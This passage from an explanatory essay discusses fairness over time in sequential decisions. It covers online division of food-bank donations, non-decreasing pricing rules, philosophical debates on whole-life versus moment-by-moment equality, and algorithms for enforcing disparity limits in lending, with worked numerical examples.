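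The standard also covers burdens such as teaching loads. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) uses a version in which a person's envy can be ended by removing either a good from the other person's share or a chore from their own.

### When nobody knows what will arrive

A food bank can't plan this way because it receives perishable donations without notice and must pass them on at once. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints* (2026) notes that He and colleagues also showed that, without knowledge of the future, no method can keep the totals EF1 after every round unless it takes back goods already handed out.

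Kahana, Segal-Halevi and Hazon (2026), in *Perpetual Fully Online Horizon-Free Approximate Fairness*, study how close a food bank can get to equality at every step. They first show that sensible rules, such as taking turns, fail. Suppose two charities take turns receiving donations, and every odd-numbered donation is valuable while every even-numbered one is almost worthless. The first charity gets every valuable donation, and the second falls further behind with every round.

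Giving each donation to whichever charity has received less value so far can also be unfair. Suppose the first donation is worth 1 to both charities and goes to charity 1. Every later donation is worth 1 to charity 1 but only 0.01 to charity 2. The next 100 donations go to charity 2, because it needs that many to bring its total up to 1. By then charity 1 has received one of 101 donations that it values equally, when its fair share would be 50.5.

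Under the rule that Kahana and colleagues propose, the food bank calculates the shortfalls everyone would have after each possible choice of recipient for a donation. It then combines these shortfalls into one number, weighting large ones much more heavily than small ones, and picks the recipient for whom the number is lowest. The food bank doesn't have to know how many donations will come or how valuable the best of them will be.

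After t rounds, no charity's shortfall exceeds a bound that grows roughly with √t, measured in units of the most valuable donation it missed. This holds after every round, so the programme can end at any time. Earlier methods with a similar bound required the final round to be fixed in advance and guaranteed the bound only for that round.

The square root comes from comparing the rule with random choice. If the food bank chose recipients at random, each charity would get its fair share on average, but the totals would drift apart by chance at about the rate of √t. The rule always picks the recipient that is best by its own measure, so it does at least as well on that measure as the average over all recipients.

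No method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Kahana and colleagues prove that donations can arrive in a way that makes some charity's shortfall after t rounds exceed about 0.18 × √t / n, where n is the number of charities and no donation is worth more than 1. For two charities and 10,000 rounds, that is a little over 9. The shortfall per round still becomes very small as t grows.

If the parties value things differently and nobody knows what will arrive, a fixed limit of 30 on the running total may be impossible to meet. A limit that grows with √t can be met. So can a fixed limit on a fading total, since Kahana and colleagues show that their bound stops growing if people give less weight to past rounds. The problem disappears if everyone agrees on what each item is worth, because giving each one to whoever has the least then keeps any two totals within the value of a single item. For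 the doughnuts, this means taking turns.

### No worse than those who came before

All these rules compare people or groups who take part over the same period. Someone who buys a product once instead compares the price they paid with what the last customer paid. A shop that charges everyone the same price on any given day would meet every per-step limit, even if it changed that price sharply from one day to the next. A customer who paid $30 on Tuesday might still resent those who paid $20 on Monday.

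Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, propose that nobody be treated worse, by more than a set margin, than anyone who received a decision earlier. In their pricing example, young people must pay no more than adults, and adults may pay at most $5 more than young people. Once a shop sells to a young person for $20, it can't charge any later adult more than $25.

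The comparison works in one direction only, so the shop may treat later customers better than earlier ones and can lower its prices at any time. If the margin between customers of the same kind is zero, it can never raise them. Salem and colleagues chose this rule so that nobody has grounds for complaint at the moment of the decision, while the firm still has room to experiment. As background, they cite a lawsuit that accused Amazon of raising the prices of essential goods by more than 450% during the pandemic.

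Under this rule, a firm that is still looking for the most profitable price must start high and come down in small steps, because it can't go back if it overshoots. Salem and colleagues show that the firm may lose little profit by being this cautious. They measure *regret*, the profit lost compared with knowing the best prices from the start. For two groups of customers, and under fairly strong assumptions about how profit depends on price, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of periods, the same rate as for the best methods without a fairness rule. For more than two groups, regret grows somewhat faster with their simpler method.

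This rule protects later customers to the disadvantage of earlier ones. Someone who bought at $30 has no claim when the price drops to $20 the next week. The rule also works only for decisions that can be repeated for everyone. It can't apply to the doughnuts, because two children go without today and are worse off than the child who had one yesterday.

Lending is an intermediate case. A lender that approved an applicant with a score of 640 in January could not refuse a similar applicant in June, even if its funds had run low, so it could never raise its cut-off. Salem and colleagues mention related work that compares each price only with those of the last few periods. A similar rule for lending, with a three-month window and a margin of 5 points on the credit score, would let the lender raise its cut-off by 5 points every three months, and no applicant would face a much stricter standard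 than people who had applied shortly before.

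## Does a later advantage make up for an earlier disadvantage?

Turn-taking, as with the doughnuts, is fair only if a good day later can make up for a bad one now. A limit on the signed average relies on the same idea, because it lets a month that favours group B cancel one that favoured group A. The moral argument for this kind of averaging has two premises. The first is that fairness compares what people have overall, not what they have at any one time. The second is that a gain at one time can compensate the same person for a loss at another. Together, these seem to imply that only the total counts, so two people with equal totals would have no complaint of unfairness, however unequal they were along the way.

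Philosophers have debated this argument since the 1980s, mostly as it applies to whole lives rather than a year of lending. The argument is most plausible when applied to a whole life, because the person who gains later is the same person who lost earlier.

### The case for counting whole lives

*Complete lives egalitarianism* is the view that people should be equal over their whole lives. Most theories of justice assume it. In *Justice and the Elderly*, McKerlie cites John Rawls, who compares people's lifetime expectations of goods such as income and opportunity, and Thomas Nagel, for whom equality concerns "the prospective quality of their lives as a whole, from birth to death". On this view, a compulsory retirement age is not automatically unfair to older workers, because everyone may benefit from the policy when young and everyone has to stop work at the same age, so it creates no inequality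 between complete lives.

Bidadanure (2016), in *Making sense of age-group justice*, explains why the view appeals to so many egalitarians, although she thinks it leaves something out. Most people regard a child and the old woman she becomes as one person. They also accept trade-offs within a life that they would reject between lives. A student may choose to live on little for ten years to have a better career, but nobody may force one person to do so to enrich another. Fairness also often depends on the past. If two people are poor at 60, but one spent a fortune and the other never had one, comparing their present incomes doesn't show that difference.

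Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, discusses kidney dialysis, which the British National Health Service at that time seemed to withhold from people over 65. Under such a rule, a patient of 64 could get treatment that an otherwise identical patient of 66 could not. This looks like discrimination at any one moment, but if the rule stays in force, it treats everyone the same over a lifetime, because everyone who reaches 66 has been 64. A rule that withheld dialysis by race would take from some people and give to others, because people don't change race as they age.

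The age rule may even benefit everyone. A health service that spends less on extending the lives of the old can afford more kinds of treatment for the young, which improves everybody's chance of reaching old age.

Daniels asks how a prudent person would spread resources over a single life without knowing their own age, health, wealth or goals. He considers an arrangement between age groups fair if it matches that plan. Giving people equal totals is not enough to pass this test, because the arrangement must also make lives go well as a whole.

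### Two classes that change places

Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, tests the view that equality matters only between whole lives with a story about two equally deserving servants of God. For 40 years Job1 enjoys every blessing while Job2 lives in misery. They then swap places for the next 40 years, so their lives are equally good overall. Temkin also imagines a caste system that treats its castes very differently but moves people between them until everyone has belonged to each caste and all lives are equally good overall. On this view, an egalitarian has no objection to either arrangement, but Temkin thinks an egalitarian should object to both.

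Dennis McKerlie used cases of this kind in *Equality and Time*, the 1989 article that opened the debate. He suggested that egalitarians should compare how people fare within each period of time, a view philosophers call *simultaneous segments egalitarianism*.

Temkin relies on his own reaction to the two stories and expects readers to share it. A survey could measure how many people do, but it couldn't settle what is fair, because a majority can be mistaken. People may also be reacting to the misery in the stories more than to the inequality.

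Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, divide each life into four stages and give each stage a numerical level of welfare. The table applies their figures to two classes of people, A and B, who are born at the same time and live for 80 years.

| Society | Class A | Class B | Signed average gap | Absolute average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
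| Places change at 40 | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lifelong classes | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under complete lives egalitarianism, the first two societies rank equally because everyone's total is 20 in both. Under the same-time view, the last two rank equally if the gaps at each stage are added up, as writers on the subject usually assume, because each has four gaps of 10. A society whose classes change places then counts as no better than one in which half the people have nothing from birth to death. Galanis and Veneziani call this conclusion paradoxical.

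The whole-life view corresponds to the signed average and the same-time view to the absolute average. Neither measure alone can distinguish all three societies, but the two together can. This fits Temkin's position that equality is a complex ideal and that each way of comparing lives is plausible in some cases and implausible in others.

McKerlie's argument is a reason not to let opposite gaps cancel, but on its own it doesn't justify a per-step limit, because a sum of gaps can stay small even if one of them is very large.

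Michael Huemer has used the conflict between the two views to argue that equality has no value in itself. One principle in his *Non-Egalitarianism* is that it makes no difference how evenly a person's welfare is spread over their life. By this principle, the first two societies in the table are equally good. The second and third also look equally good when each half is considered separately, since one class always has 10 and the other 0, and the only possible difference is which class has 10. If the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its halves, lifelong classes are no worse than equality.

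An egalitarian can reject the last step. Lifelong classes are worse because the same people are at the bottom in both halves, which is not apparent from either half alone. But the argument is a problem for anyone who believes both that gains and losses within a life cancel out and that society should be judged moment by moment.

### How long is a moment?

The same-time view must also specify how long each stage lasts. Suppose that in every 20-year stage, A is 3 points ahead of B for the first decade and 2 points behind for the second. Over the whole stage A is 1 point ahead, so a rule applied to 20-year stages would help B. A rule applied to decades would help B in the first and A in the second. Bidadanure objects that McKerlie gives no reason to prefer one length to another, and concludes that whole lives are the least arbitrary period for judging whether a distribution is fair.

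The lender's monthly limit has the same problem, because a monthly approval rate is itself an average over four weeks. If equal numbers from each group apply every week, a lender could approve only applicants from A in the first fortnight and only applicants from B in the second, and still report a disparity of zero for the month. A per-step limit therefore still allows averaging within each step, and whoever sets the limit needs a reason for the step's length. One possible reason is how long applicants can wait. If rent is due every month, a refusal that lasts a fortnight may do little harm, but someone refused for three months may lose their home.

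But the whole-life view doesn't support a yearly average either, because a calendar year is as arbitrary a part of a life as a month. Someone who applies for a single loan has no other months with the lender that could make up for a bad one, and someone who has been a customer for 20 years may have gains and losses well outside that year.

### Losses that a later gain cannot repair

A later advantage can make up for an earlier disadvantage only if the person is still alive to receive it. In the society whose classes change places at 40, a member of class B who dies at that age has had a total of 0, compared with 20 for a member of class A who dies at the same age. Similarly, in the vaccine example, a later delivery does not help people who have already died.

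A later advantage can't undo some losses. Suppose a lender refuses a tenant a small loan in January, and her landlord evicts her in February. A generous loan in June won't give her back her old home or her children's places at the local school. A shortfall of money is easier to make up. If a shopkeeper gets £1,000 too little credit one month and £1,000 too much the next, she may end up no worse off, provided she could cover the shortfall in the meantime, which people with no savings and no other lender often can't do.

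Temkin argues in *Aggregation within lives* (2009) that adding up gains and losses sometimes gives the wrong answer even within one life. If he is right, many small benefits later need not outweigh one terrible loss. Ten years of slightly cheaper credit might save the tenant more money than the eviction cost her and still not make up for being evicted.

A total also ignores the order in which things happen. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman observes that people would rather have a life that gets better than one that gets worse, even if the good and bad periods are otherwise the same. By that standard, the members of the two classes that change places don't have equally good lives, because B's rise while A's fall. Someone who thinks fairness should be judged over whole lives could accept this and judge a life by something other than the sum of its stages. The signed average can't reflect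 the difference, because reordering the disparities doesn't change it.

Parfit (1973) questions whether the person who gains later is the same person in the way that matters. He points out that memory, character and intention connect different parts of a life to varying degrees. A man of 75 may remember little of what he wanted at 25 and care about different things. If compensation depends on such connections, a benefit in old age does less to make up for a loss in youth than a benefit a year after the loss would. This problem is serious when classes change places after 40 years, but slight when a lender's customers wait from January to June.

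### Being under someone's power

Bidadanure thinks the main thing wrong with alternating castes is the relation between them. While one caste rules, its members have arbitrary control over the other's lives. When the castes change places, a second period of domination begins, with different victims, and the first is not undone. The castes lack what philosophers call *relational equality*, which requires that people live together as equals, without some dominating, exploiting or despising others. A later benefit cannot create this equality for the years in which it was missing.

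Unlike McKerlie's objection, this one doesn't apply to every gap. Bidadanure imagines a society in which some people own luxury cars and everyone else has an ordinary car that meets their needs. If luxury cars bring no extra status, nobody is in a position to dominate or look down on anyone, and a relational egalitarian has no strong reason to object. Someone who cares about fair shares might still ask why only some people have luxury cars.

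Daniels, who defends unequal treatment by age, also hesitates to extend that defense to liberty. He imagines a society in which everyone works for a bare living from age 20 to 30 and then receives an annuity or full citizenship. He is reluctant to call this unfair to the young if the arrangement lasts, since every generation goes through it, but he suggests that liberties may be a good that a society should not ration or save up in this way.

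McKerlie's *Unequal City* is a harder case for the relational view. Its old people live in miserable, overcrowded homes while the young live in comfort, and each generation moves from the good homes to the bad ones as it ages. Nobody rules over the old, so Bidadanure relies on the prediction that people who live apart in poor conditions will probably lose the respect of others and have less say in how the city is run. A city could in principle avoid that outcome. She does have evidence that an age group can have low status even though everyone passes through it. In a report on attitudes in European countries, people in their twenties scored lower for being viewed with respect in Britain than in any other country.

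*Relational and Distributive Equality* (2023) argues that some concerns about shares apply at a single moment and some concerns about relations extend over a long period, so the two kinds of equality can't be distinguished by time alone. The lender's persistent history could be an example of a long-term concern about relations. A gap of 10 points in one month gives nobody power over group B, but the same gap every month for ten years may confirm a belief that its members are second-class customers.

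How far the relational argument applies to a lender therefore depends on the kind of disparity. A slightly lower approval rate for group B in January has little in common with serfdom. If a lender turned away everyone in group B that month because of their group, it would be treating them as inferiors, and favouring the group in February would not undo that. Relational egalitarians hold that nobody should dominate anyone at any time, so a ban on such conduct has to apply at every step. But a numerical limit on approval rates may not detect domination or contempt.

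### Is the gap the problem, or the hardship?

Temkin's stories and the Unequal City all contain great misery as well as inequality. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, argues that taking such cases seriously should lead us to care about the worse off instead of about the gap. On this *priority view*, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Changing the numbers helps to separate the two explanations. If the classes that change places had 100 and 90 instead of 10 and 0, the gap at each stage would be just as large, but nobody would be in misery. Someone who objects only to the first version is objecting mainly to the hardship. In that version, the gap would disappear if the better-off class fell to 0, but this would help nobody. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection* to equality. It also applies to limits on disparity in lending, because a lender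 that approves no one meets them all.

Another explanation is that everyone should have enough at every stage of life. Bidadanure discusses an example by Paula Casal, where someone can help either a woman in her eighties, who has lived very well but now faces hardship, or a teenager who faces a whole life of lower quality. Equality between complete lives favours the teenager, but Casal thinks it could still be wrong to let the old woman fall below some critical level. Gosseries (2023), in *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, also accepts that complete-life equality needs additional constraints between age groups, but thinks guarantees of "enough" should be less extensive than Bidadanure proposes.

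Part of the disagreement is about what counts as enough. Bidadanure distinguishes having enough to meet basic needs, enough to live normally by the standards of one's society, and enough to be free from domination. Unlike basic needs, the last two standards depend on what others have, so guaranteeing either one already limits inequality at each moment.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) proposes comparing the best part of one person's life with the best part of another's, the second-best with the second-best, and so on down to the worst. By this method, the classes that change places are equal, since each has two stages at 10 and two at 0. But a person with 10, 10, 0, 0 and a person with 5, 5, 5, 5 are unequal, although their totals are the same. Galanis and Veneziani find the ethical basis of this method unclear, but it does account for how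 bad each person's worst period was, which both averages can miss.

A limit on disparity can't guarantee that anyone has enough. A gap of 15 points may mean approval rates of 95% and 80%, or of 20% and 5%, and in the second case almost nobody in group B can borrow. If the concern is that people may be unable to get credit in an emergency, requiring a minimum approval rate every month would address it more directly than limiting the gap.

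### What equality at every moment can cost

Strict equality at each moment would rule out many arrangements that harm nobody. Two nurses who alternate weekend shifts are unequal every weekend, and both may prefer this to splitting each shift in half. Neither nurse ends up in hardship or under the other's power, so the main objections to changing places don't apply.

Equality between people of different ages can make everyone worse off. Suppose one young person and one old person are alive at any time, and the state can pay for one training course in each period. A full course is worth 10 to a young person and 4 to an old one, and half a course is worth half as much. If the state always gives each person half, everyone gains 5 in youth and 2 in old age, for a lifetime total of 7. If it always gives the whole course to the young person, everyone gains 10.

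Galanis and Veneziani find a related result in an overlapping-generations model of an economy. Under the policy that does the most for the worst off, people have equal totals over their lives and are equal to others at the same stage of life, but young and old people alive at the same time are unequal. When Galanis and Veneziani relax the model's assumptions, equality between people alive at the same time remains the hardest of the three kinds to combine with help for the worst off. They conclude that society should aim for equality at corresponding stages of life. For a lender, this would mean comparing first-time applicants in June with first-time applicants in January.

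These benefits depend on stable rules. In the training example, someone who is old when the state switches to the second policy had half a course in youth and now gets nothing, for a total of 5. They lose 2 so that later generations can gain 3. A review of McKerlie's book *Justice between the Young and the Old* also assumes stable rules when it argues that the conflict between same-time and lifetime equality disappears if transfers from young to old continue unchanged, because each generation then pays when it is young and receives when it is old. A lender that changes its policy mid-year also creates a transitional group, who face the old policy first and the new one later.

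McKerlie points out that resources often do more good earlier in life and that many people never reach extreme old age, so a prudent plan that maximises the quality of a whole life might combine a happy youth with misery at the end. He thinks that someone who is suffering in old age has a claim to be helped now, even if a prudent person would not have saved for it. Reasons that concern whole lives may outweigh this claim, but in his view they don't cancel it.

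Equality from now on can also make an earlier inequality permanent. Suppose reformers arrive in the society of alternating classes just before the change at 40, and give everyone 5 at each remaining stage. The members of class A finish with 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 30, and those of class B with 0 + 0 + 5 + 5 = 10. The reform has removed the advantage that B's members were due to receive in the second half of their lives. Letting the classes change places would make the totals equal, but would put A's members under B's power for 40 years. The reformers could instead abolish the classes and give B's members more from then on, which would reduce the difference in totals without letting either class rule the other.

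### When different people apply each month

So far, the person who gained later was the person who had lost earlier. When the limit is on the disparity between groups, they are often different people. Suppose 100 people from each group apply to the lender every month. In January it approves 65 from A and 35 from B, and in February it does the reverse. The disparities are 30 and −30 percentage points, and each group has 100 approvals from 200 applications.

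If the same people apply for short-term credit in both months, and everyone within a group has the same chance of approval each month, each person can expect one approval on average, whichever group they belong to. Group B's higher approval rate in February then compensates its members for January. If different people apply each month, the February loans don't help those who lost out in January. In January, 30 more people from group B would have had a loan at group A's approval rate, and in February, 30 more people from group A would have had one at group B's rate. The signed average of the two gaps is zero, but 60 people have lost out and received nothing in return.

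Daniels's distinction between age and race applies directly to averages over time. In *Problems with prudence* (2010), he says his account of fairness between age groups depends on treating persons as the basic units of justice, so that moving goods within a life differs from moving them between people. Months resemble ages only if the same people pass through all of them. If they don't, an average over months treats a whole group as one long-lived person. Rawls similarly criticized utilitarianism for applying to society a kind of trade-off that makes sense only within one life.

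Temkin holds that individuals are the proper objects of moral concern, and that groups matter because of their members. On his view, equality would favour transfers from better-off white people to worse-off Black people, but not from worse-off white people to better-off Black people, even if Black people are worse off on average. The US Supreme Court also gave weight to individuals in *Connecticut v. Teal*, when it ruled that an employer's balanced overall results did not excuse a test that had excluded particular candidates.

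Part of the same objection applies to a monthly limit on approval rates. Approving 35 applicants from group B in January does nothing for the 65 whom the lender refused, and equal rates that month would not compensate them either. Equal monthly rates can indicate that members of both groups had the same chance when they applied, but only if the lender treats similar applicants alike. The advantage of the per-step limit is that it compares people who apply at the same time, so the lender can't use February's applicants to balance January's.

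### Can a later month repay a group?

One defence of averaging is that members of a group have the same prospects before they know when they will apply. Someone who needs a loan to replace a broken boiler, for example, rarely chooses the month. If a member of group B is equally likely to need a loan in January or February, their chance of approval is (35% + 65%) / 2 = 50%, the same as for a member of group A. On this view, the lender's policy is fair at the start of the year, and any later difference in their chances is due to luck.

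As with pooled rates, it matters whether the two groups apply at similar times. If three-quarters of B's members need their loans in January, and A's members are evenly spread, B's average chance falls to 42.5%. The defence would also allow a lender to toss a single coin on New Year's Day and refuse everyone in the losing group all year, solely because of their group. A group B applicant refused in January has a similar complaint about the alternating policy, since group A applicants had nearly twice the chance of approval that month.

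Another defence is that a group can itself suffer a wrong and receive reparations. Native Americans and Aboriginal Australians, for example, have sought reparations for wrongs to their ancestors. One possible justification for such claims is that a people, like a nation or a church, continues to exist while its members change. Another is that descendants still suffer harm, so the payment compensates living people for their own losses. Temkin's individualism is compatible with the second justification. He accepts that there may be political and practical reasons to respond to discrimination by focusing on groups, as long as the ultimate concern is for their members.

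Averaging over a group is easier to defend the more its members share their gains and losses. If group B consists of the residents of one district, January's refusals may lead to shop closures and job losses there, which would also hurt some of February's applicants. Extra loans to the district can then help both them and the applicants refused in January. If the groups are men and women across a whole country, a loan to one woman in February does much less for another who was refused in January.

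Even if a lender can make up for an earlier disadvantage, that doesn't justify planning to cause one. A driver who pays for a damaged fence makes good the owner's loss, but intending to pay didn't give the driver the right to damage it. Under a limit on the signed average, set in advance, the lender may disadvantage a group now if it favors the group enough later, and the people who bear the loss have no say.

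A lender that discovers a gap can usually do better than create an opposite one. It can reassess the 65 applicants from group B whom it refused in January, using the standard it applied to group A, and offer loans to those who meet it. Some will no longer need the money, and the offer comes too late for the tenant who lost her home. But the loans go to the people whom the lender treated unfairly, and February's applicants from group A aren't put at a disadvantage to offset January's gap.

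## How is each kind of limit enforced?

An average limit lets the lender choose which months are unequal, so the usual way to enforce it is to penalize disparity rather than forbid it. A per-step limit requires a separate constraint for every month, and a limit on the running total requires a record of past disparity. A supervisor who does not control the lender's policy can also install a program that overrides individual decisions.

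### A price that follows the disparity

In the earlier five-month example, the lender could work out the right penalty λ because it knew all five months in advance. Du and colleagues designed an algorithm for a decision-maker who knows only what has happened so far. It steers the signed sum of the disparities towards zero, using one price, λ_A, for favouring A and another, λ_B, for favouring B. After each step it updates both:

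λ_A ← max(0, λ_A + μ·g_t)

λ_B ← max(0, λ_B − μ·g_t).

Here g_t is their symbol for the disparity d_t, and μ determines how strongly the penalty weights λ_A and λ_B react to it. A month that favours A raises λ_A and lowers λ_B, and a month that favours B does the opposite, but neither weight can fall below zero. At the next step, the lender uses these weights to penalise disparity when it chooses its policy. It doesn't yet know the new month's costs and disparities, so it uses last month's, with an extra term that discourages large changes of policy.

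A simplified version is easy to run by hand. Suppose the lender knows what disparity would earn it this month, and that d points of disparity earn a_t · d − d²/2 thousand pounds, as before. With the two prices λ_A and λ_B, its best choice of disparity is a_t − λ_A + λ_B. Let μ be 0.5 and a_t be 10 in every month except the third, when it is −10 because favouring B earns more.

| Month | a_t | λ_A | λ_B | Disparity | Running total |
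|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | −10 | 7.5 | 0 | −17.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 8.75 | 18.75 | 16.25 |

The 10-point disparity in month 1 raises λ_A to 5, which halves the disparity in month 2. In month 3 the lender would favour B by 10 points anyway, and λ_A adds another 7.5. This 17.5-point gap lowers λ_A to zero and raises λ_B to 8.75, so in month 4 the lender favours A by almost 19 points.

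Without the multipliers, the disparities would have been 10, 10, −10 and 10, with an average of 5. The multipliers reduce the average to about 4.1 but nearly double the largest gap. Part of the swing in month 4 comes from the floor at zero. λ_B couldn't fall in the first two months, so A's early lead did not offset λ_B's rise after month 3. A single multiplier that could go negative would always equal μ times the running total of the disparities, and the gap in month 4 would be 11.25 points.

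The long-run guarantee follows from the update itself. The floor can only make a price higher than it would otherwise be, so after T steps λ_A is at least μ times the signed sum, and λ_B is at least μ times the same sum with its sign reversed. If neither price ever exceeds some ceiling, then

|d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T| ≤ ceiling / μ,

and with a fixed ceiling and a fixed μ the average shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the example, λ_A ends at 9.375, so the sum can be at most 18.75, and it is 16.25.

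Du and colleagues prove that such a ceiling exists under several conditions. At every step, the lender must be able to favour either group by at least some amount ε, and the disparity that any given policy produces must change by less than ε from one step to the next. A sudden change in who applies could break the second condition. Costs and disparities must also be convex functions of the decision, meaning their graphs never bend downwards. The logistic model in their test on American adults lacks this property because its approval probabilities follow an S-shaped curve. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good result in that test, where the algorithm's costs were about the same as the per-step method's.

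A larger μ tightens the bound on total disparity but can raise costs. In a simulated electricity market with cyclical supply and demand, a larger μ reduced total disparity and raised the average cost. The theorem assumes that every disparity has some maximum size and guarantees nothing more about single steps.

The same method can enforce a limit above zero. For the absolute average, it needs only one penalty weight, which changes by μ(|d_t| − κ) each month but never falls below zero. With κ = 10 and μ = 0.5, a gap of 30 points raises the weight by 10, and a gap of 2 points lowers it by up to 4. In the spike history (2, 2, 2, 2, 30), the weight stays at zero for the first four months and rises only after month 5, so the 30-point gap in that month is not penalized.

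### One constraint for every step

Deng and colleagues introduced a learning method that maximises reward over a whole trajectory while requiring fairness at each step. Earlier work by Zhang, Tu and colleagues also kept the groups equal at every step, but its decision-maker considered only the immediate benefit. Deng and colleagues divide time into *episodes* of H steps, such as one admissions season, and the algorithm improves its policy from one episode to the next. For demographic parity, the policy must satisfy

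|P(approval in A at step h) − P(approval in B at step h)| ≤ c_h for every h from 1 to H.

The algorithm estimates how people will respond to decisions by counting how often each situation led to each other one in earlier episodes. It then searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies all H constraints. The tolerance c_h starts wide so that errors in the estimates don't rule out the best policy, and it narrows as data accumulate.

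The algorithm also has to try decisions whose results are still uncertain. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried decisions and gives applicants at every credit score some chance of approval. In the version that Deng and colleagues analyse, the minimum chance in episode k is k^(−1/3), which is 50% in episode 8 and 10% in episode 1,000. A real lender using this method would have to approve many people it expects to default.

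The theory makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a person in any situation has some chance of moving to any other in a single step, even from the lowest credit score to the highest. The second is that the best policy has some chance of approving and some chance of refusing a person at every score, which rules out a strict cut-off.

Under these assumptions, the bound on violations shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/3), apart from a factor that grows very slowly, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many episodes. Du and colleagues' bound on average disparity shrinks at the same rate, but with the number of steps rather than episodes.

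Although the constraints apply to each step, Deng and colleagues measure violations by the average size of the gap over the H steps. In their experiment H is 8, so a single gap can be up to 8 times the average. An average of 1 point could mean 1 point at every step, or 8 points at one step and none at the others. Since H is fixed, the bound on the worst step still tightens as episodes accumulate, but it is 8 times as large as the bound on the average.

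The experiment uses American credit-score data for Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, grouped into five score levels. Deng and colleagues chose how scores change after each decision. They also gave the lender a strong reason to discriminate. At the same score, a repaid loan earned nine times as much in one group as in the other, and a default cost a ninth as much. The algorithm revised its policy 16 times, the last time after 262,144 episodes, and each experiment was repeated five times. They compared the algorithm with two baselines, one with no fairness rule and one that subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared gap. For the same reward, the constrained policy had smaller average violations under both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Its results also varied much less between repeats.

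A fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a constraint, as the example of the lender with gains of a_t · d − d²/2 shows. If the penalty is w · d², the lender's best gap is a_t / (1 + 2w). With w = 1.5, the gap is 10 points when a_t is 40, which just meets a limit of 10. But the gap rises to 15 when a_t is 60, and falls to 2.5 when a_t is 10, even though the limit allows up to 10. The weight would have to change from month to month to keep the gap at the limit whenever the lender would otherwise exceed it.

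Problems with per-step constraints are also harder to solve. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and the researchers gave their solver up to 300 seconds for each one. In some months, no solution may exist. When Du and colleagues tried a per-step limit in the electricity market with cyclical supply and demand, they often found that no decision could meet it and had to loosen the limit.

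Deng and colleagues suggest extending their method to endless trajectories by discounting the gap at each step. That would weaken the limit over time unless the tolerance shrank as well. If the discounted gap may be at most 10 points and each step is weighted at 90% of the one before, the undiscounted gap can reach 100 points by step 22.

*Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses penalties during training instead. Its algorithm lowers a decision's score if the disparity is above a threshold, and lowers it further if the disparity then grows. With a threshold of 10 points and equal weights of 1, a decision made at a disparity of 14 loses 4 points from its score if the disparity falls to 12, and 7 if it rises to 17. In simulations of lending, vaccine distribution and incident monitoring, the resulting policies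 earned more reward and violated fairness less than known hand-designed strategies. Yu and colleagues criticise methods based on constrained Markov decision processes for reducing violations only in expectation, and only with unlimited training. But their own penalties apply only during training, so nothing prevents the finished policy from exceeding the threshold.

### Remembering who is ahead

A lender can check a per-step limit from this month's applications alone. To meet a limit on the running total, it also needs to know which group its past decisions have favored. Two lenders with identical applicants today may need to make opposite decisions because of what they did last year. The usual policy in a Markov decision process depends only on the present state, so it would treat both lenders the same way.

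Alamdari and colleagues solve this by adding a memory to the state. In the doughnut example, the memory holds the number of doughnuts each child has received, and the algorithm updates it after every decision. Checking fairness every three months also requires a counter for the month. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough if and only if a machine with finitely many internal states could compute each party's status from the history.

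A running-total limit passes this test, unlike a total that can grow forever. If disparities come in whole points and the limit is 30, the memory needs 62 values, one for each total from −30 to 30 and one to record a breach. In practice, tracking the full total also works if the run is short.

But memory makes learning slower. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' simulations, a shop with five customers bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. The customers' doughnut totals can form more than 96 million combinations, and an ordinary learning algorithm would have to learn from experience what to do in each one.

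Their method, *FairQCM*, learns more from each experience by also calculating what would have happened with a different memory, which here means different doughnut totals. It can calculate this exactly because the totals don't affect who comes to the counter. Suppose A has had three doughnuts and B one, and A gets the next. If fairness is scored by adding one to each total and multiplying, the result is 5 × 2 = 10. If A had started with one doughnut and B with three, the same decision would have given 3 × 4 = 12. The algorithm learns from this one real decision that serving A is better when A is behind.

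In the doughnut simulation, each customer was only sometimes at the counter, and a doughnut given to an absent customer was wasted. FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than the other learning methods, including one that stored the same totals but didn't generate imaginary experiences. A neural network that learned its own summary of the past stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

FairQCM also scored best in a lending simulation, where a bank made one loan at each of 40 steps and aimed for a profit margin of at least 10%. All the methods reached that margin. The score was the difference in how many loans the two groups received, so equal numbers would count as fair even if one group had many more applicants.

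Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version of FairQCM that stores its estimates in a table eventually learns the best possible policy, provided that it keeps trying every decision in every situation. Their simulations used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. In both versions, the best policy is the one with the highest discounted sum of fairness scores, so fair steps can still make up for an unfair one. The algorithm can use its memory to detect when one party is far ahead, but a hard limit needs a rule that forbids any decision that would exceed it.

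### Overriding single decisions

Cano and colleagues introduced the *fairness shield* in 2024, a separate program that can forbid decisions by a lender's system. It receives each applicant's group, the system's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation. It then makes the final decision, aiming to end the period within the limit at the lowest expected cost.

The program works backwards from the end of the period, where any result above the limit has an infinite cost. For each earlier point, it compares the expected costs of accepting and overriding the recommendation. For demographic parity, the program needs only the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group.

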